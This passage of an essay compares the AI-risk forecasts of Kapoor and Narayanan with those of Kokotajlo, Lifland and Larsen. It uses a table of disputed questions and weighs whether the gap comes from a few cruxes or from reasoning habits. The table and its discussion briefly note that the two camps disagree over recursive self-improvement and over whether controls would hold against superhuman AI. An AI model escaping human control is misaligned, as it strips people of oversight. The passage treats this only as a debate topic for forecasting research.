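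Both sides expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. That forecast already looks wrong if mathematics counts as science, because OpenAI's agents resolved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. An outcome that both sides thought unlikely can still favour one of them, but without their probabilities nobody can say by how much.

The joint statement also sets out differences under many of the points, and some are much easier to check than others.

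| Question | Kapoor and Narayanan | Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| When will AI reliably handle simple online errands? | Probably in much more than 10 years | Probably within 10 years | Repeated trials on real websites |
| Do high benchmark scores mean AI can do the real work? | The gap is large | The gap is smaller, and some tests are good evidence about AI research | Comparing scores with what AI does in companies |
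| Will people still outperform the best AI in many jobs? | Yes, for at least 50 years | Not once strong AGI exists | Later measurement, which could refute the first view early |
| If AI automates AI research, will its abilities grow explosively? | Probably not, because of limits such as a lack of real-world data | Yes | Waiting for it to happen |
| Would other controls be enough if alignment remained unsolved? | They would help to manage AI's effects | They would fail as AI became increasingly superhuman | Waiting until such systems exist |

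The last two questions are the most closely connected to catastrophe, but we can answer them only once the danger has arrived. We can check the first two soon, but an AI that books flights perfectly would give us little evidence about whether people could control a superintelligence.

The two sides also disagree about which questions are cruxes. Alexander considers recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves its own successors, a crux. Narayanan and Kapoor say it isn't one for them, because better AI design can't remove obstacles outside the AI. But a footnote to the joint statement quotes them as saying their thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens. That makes it a crux in the graded sense, even if it wouldn't reverse their view.

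A year later, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation that will study progress towards self-improvement, along with AI's effects on jobs and institutions. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but see a growing gap between its performance on tasks with easily verifiable results and on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote. The researchers plan to repeat the tests regularly with better models.

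Of the differences that bear directly on self-improvement, this one is the easiest to check. It also explains how someone could accept the proof about Navier–Stokes without expecting AI to take over research, since a computer can check a proof but not whether a research question was worth asking. People may reclassify a task as "verifiable" whenever AI succeeds at it. To prevent this, both sides could choose the tasks and reviewers now, and write down what they would conclude if reviewers accepted the papers in 2027 or were still rejecting them in 2030.

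But Narayanan and Kapoor's main claim is that AI will affect society slowly even if its abilities improve rapidly. In their 2025 guide, they wrote that a breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their view. Rapid adoption of AI in fields with strict rules and established ways of working would be better evidence against it. The two sides disagree even about how fast AI is spreading now, which better measurement could help to settle. If they still disagreed after accepting the same measurements, that would be some evidence for the common-habit hypothesis.

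People can look for common ground without settling these questions. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) proposes two requirements for benefiting from AI: conditions in which people coexist with it and keep meaningful control over their lives, and enough international stability to create those conditions. People can pursue aims like these without agreeing on the size of the risk, so their agreement on the aims is little evidence for or against either hypothesis.

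### What each hypothesis means for the search

The best evidence that the debate comes down to a few cruxes is that disagreements often concentrate in a few places. The last two premises in Carlsmith's chain accounted for more than 90% of the gap between his estimate and the superforecasters'. Riley and Flint could expect a single question to close almost a quarter of the gap between them. If these cases are typical, researchers should keep looking for better questions, including ones about the 2030s and 2040s, and spend more on experiments that could answer some of them early.

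The best evidence for the common-habit hypothesis is that people who agree about the next few years can still disagree widely about what comes after. Rosenberg and colleagues also cite each camp's low trust in the other's experts, and argue that people who disagreed only about facts would react more strongly to new information. This is weaker evidence, because someone who thinks the other side is wrong about one crucial fact also has a reason to discount its opinions.

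If habits explain most of the gap, testing them would be more useful than asking another hundred questions about AI. The two sides could agree on a rule for selecting past predictions about new technologies that relied on several untested steps, each forecast how many came true, and then count. In effect, this would turn a habit into a crux. The two sides would at least be discussing the source of their disagreement, though they might still argue about whether the past cases resemble AI, and anyone who thinks AI has no precedent could reject the exercise.

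A mixture of the two seems most likely. Habits may determine where people start and how much evidence they demand, while a few long-term questions determine how far they end up from their opponents. Narayanan and Kapoor's own account fits this view. They describe a worldview as a tight bundle of assumptions, vocabulary and evidence, and think that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be completely wrong than slightly wrong. Yet they also say that their arguments about the economy and about safety barely overlap, so a reader can accept one set and reject the other.

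Two people can find out which explanation fits them before they write any forecasting questions. Each lists the five beliefs that matter most to their estimate, and the other gives a new estimate supposing all five are true. If accepting Mei's five beliefs would move Jonas from 2% to 15%, they should work through her list. If it would move him only to 3%, they should put the list aside and ask which past events each of them had in mind when they chose their first number.
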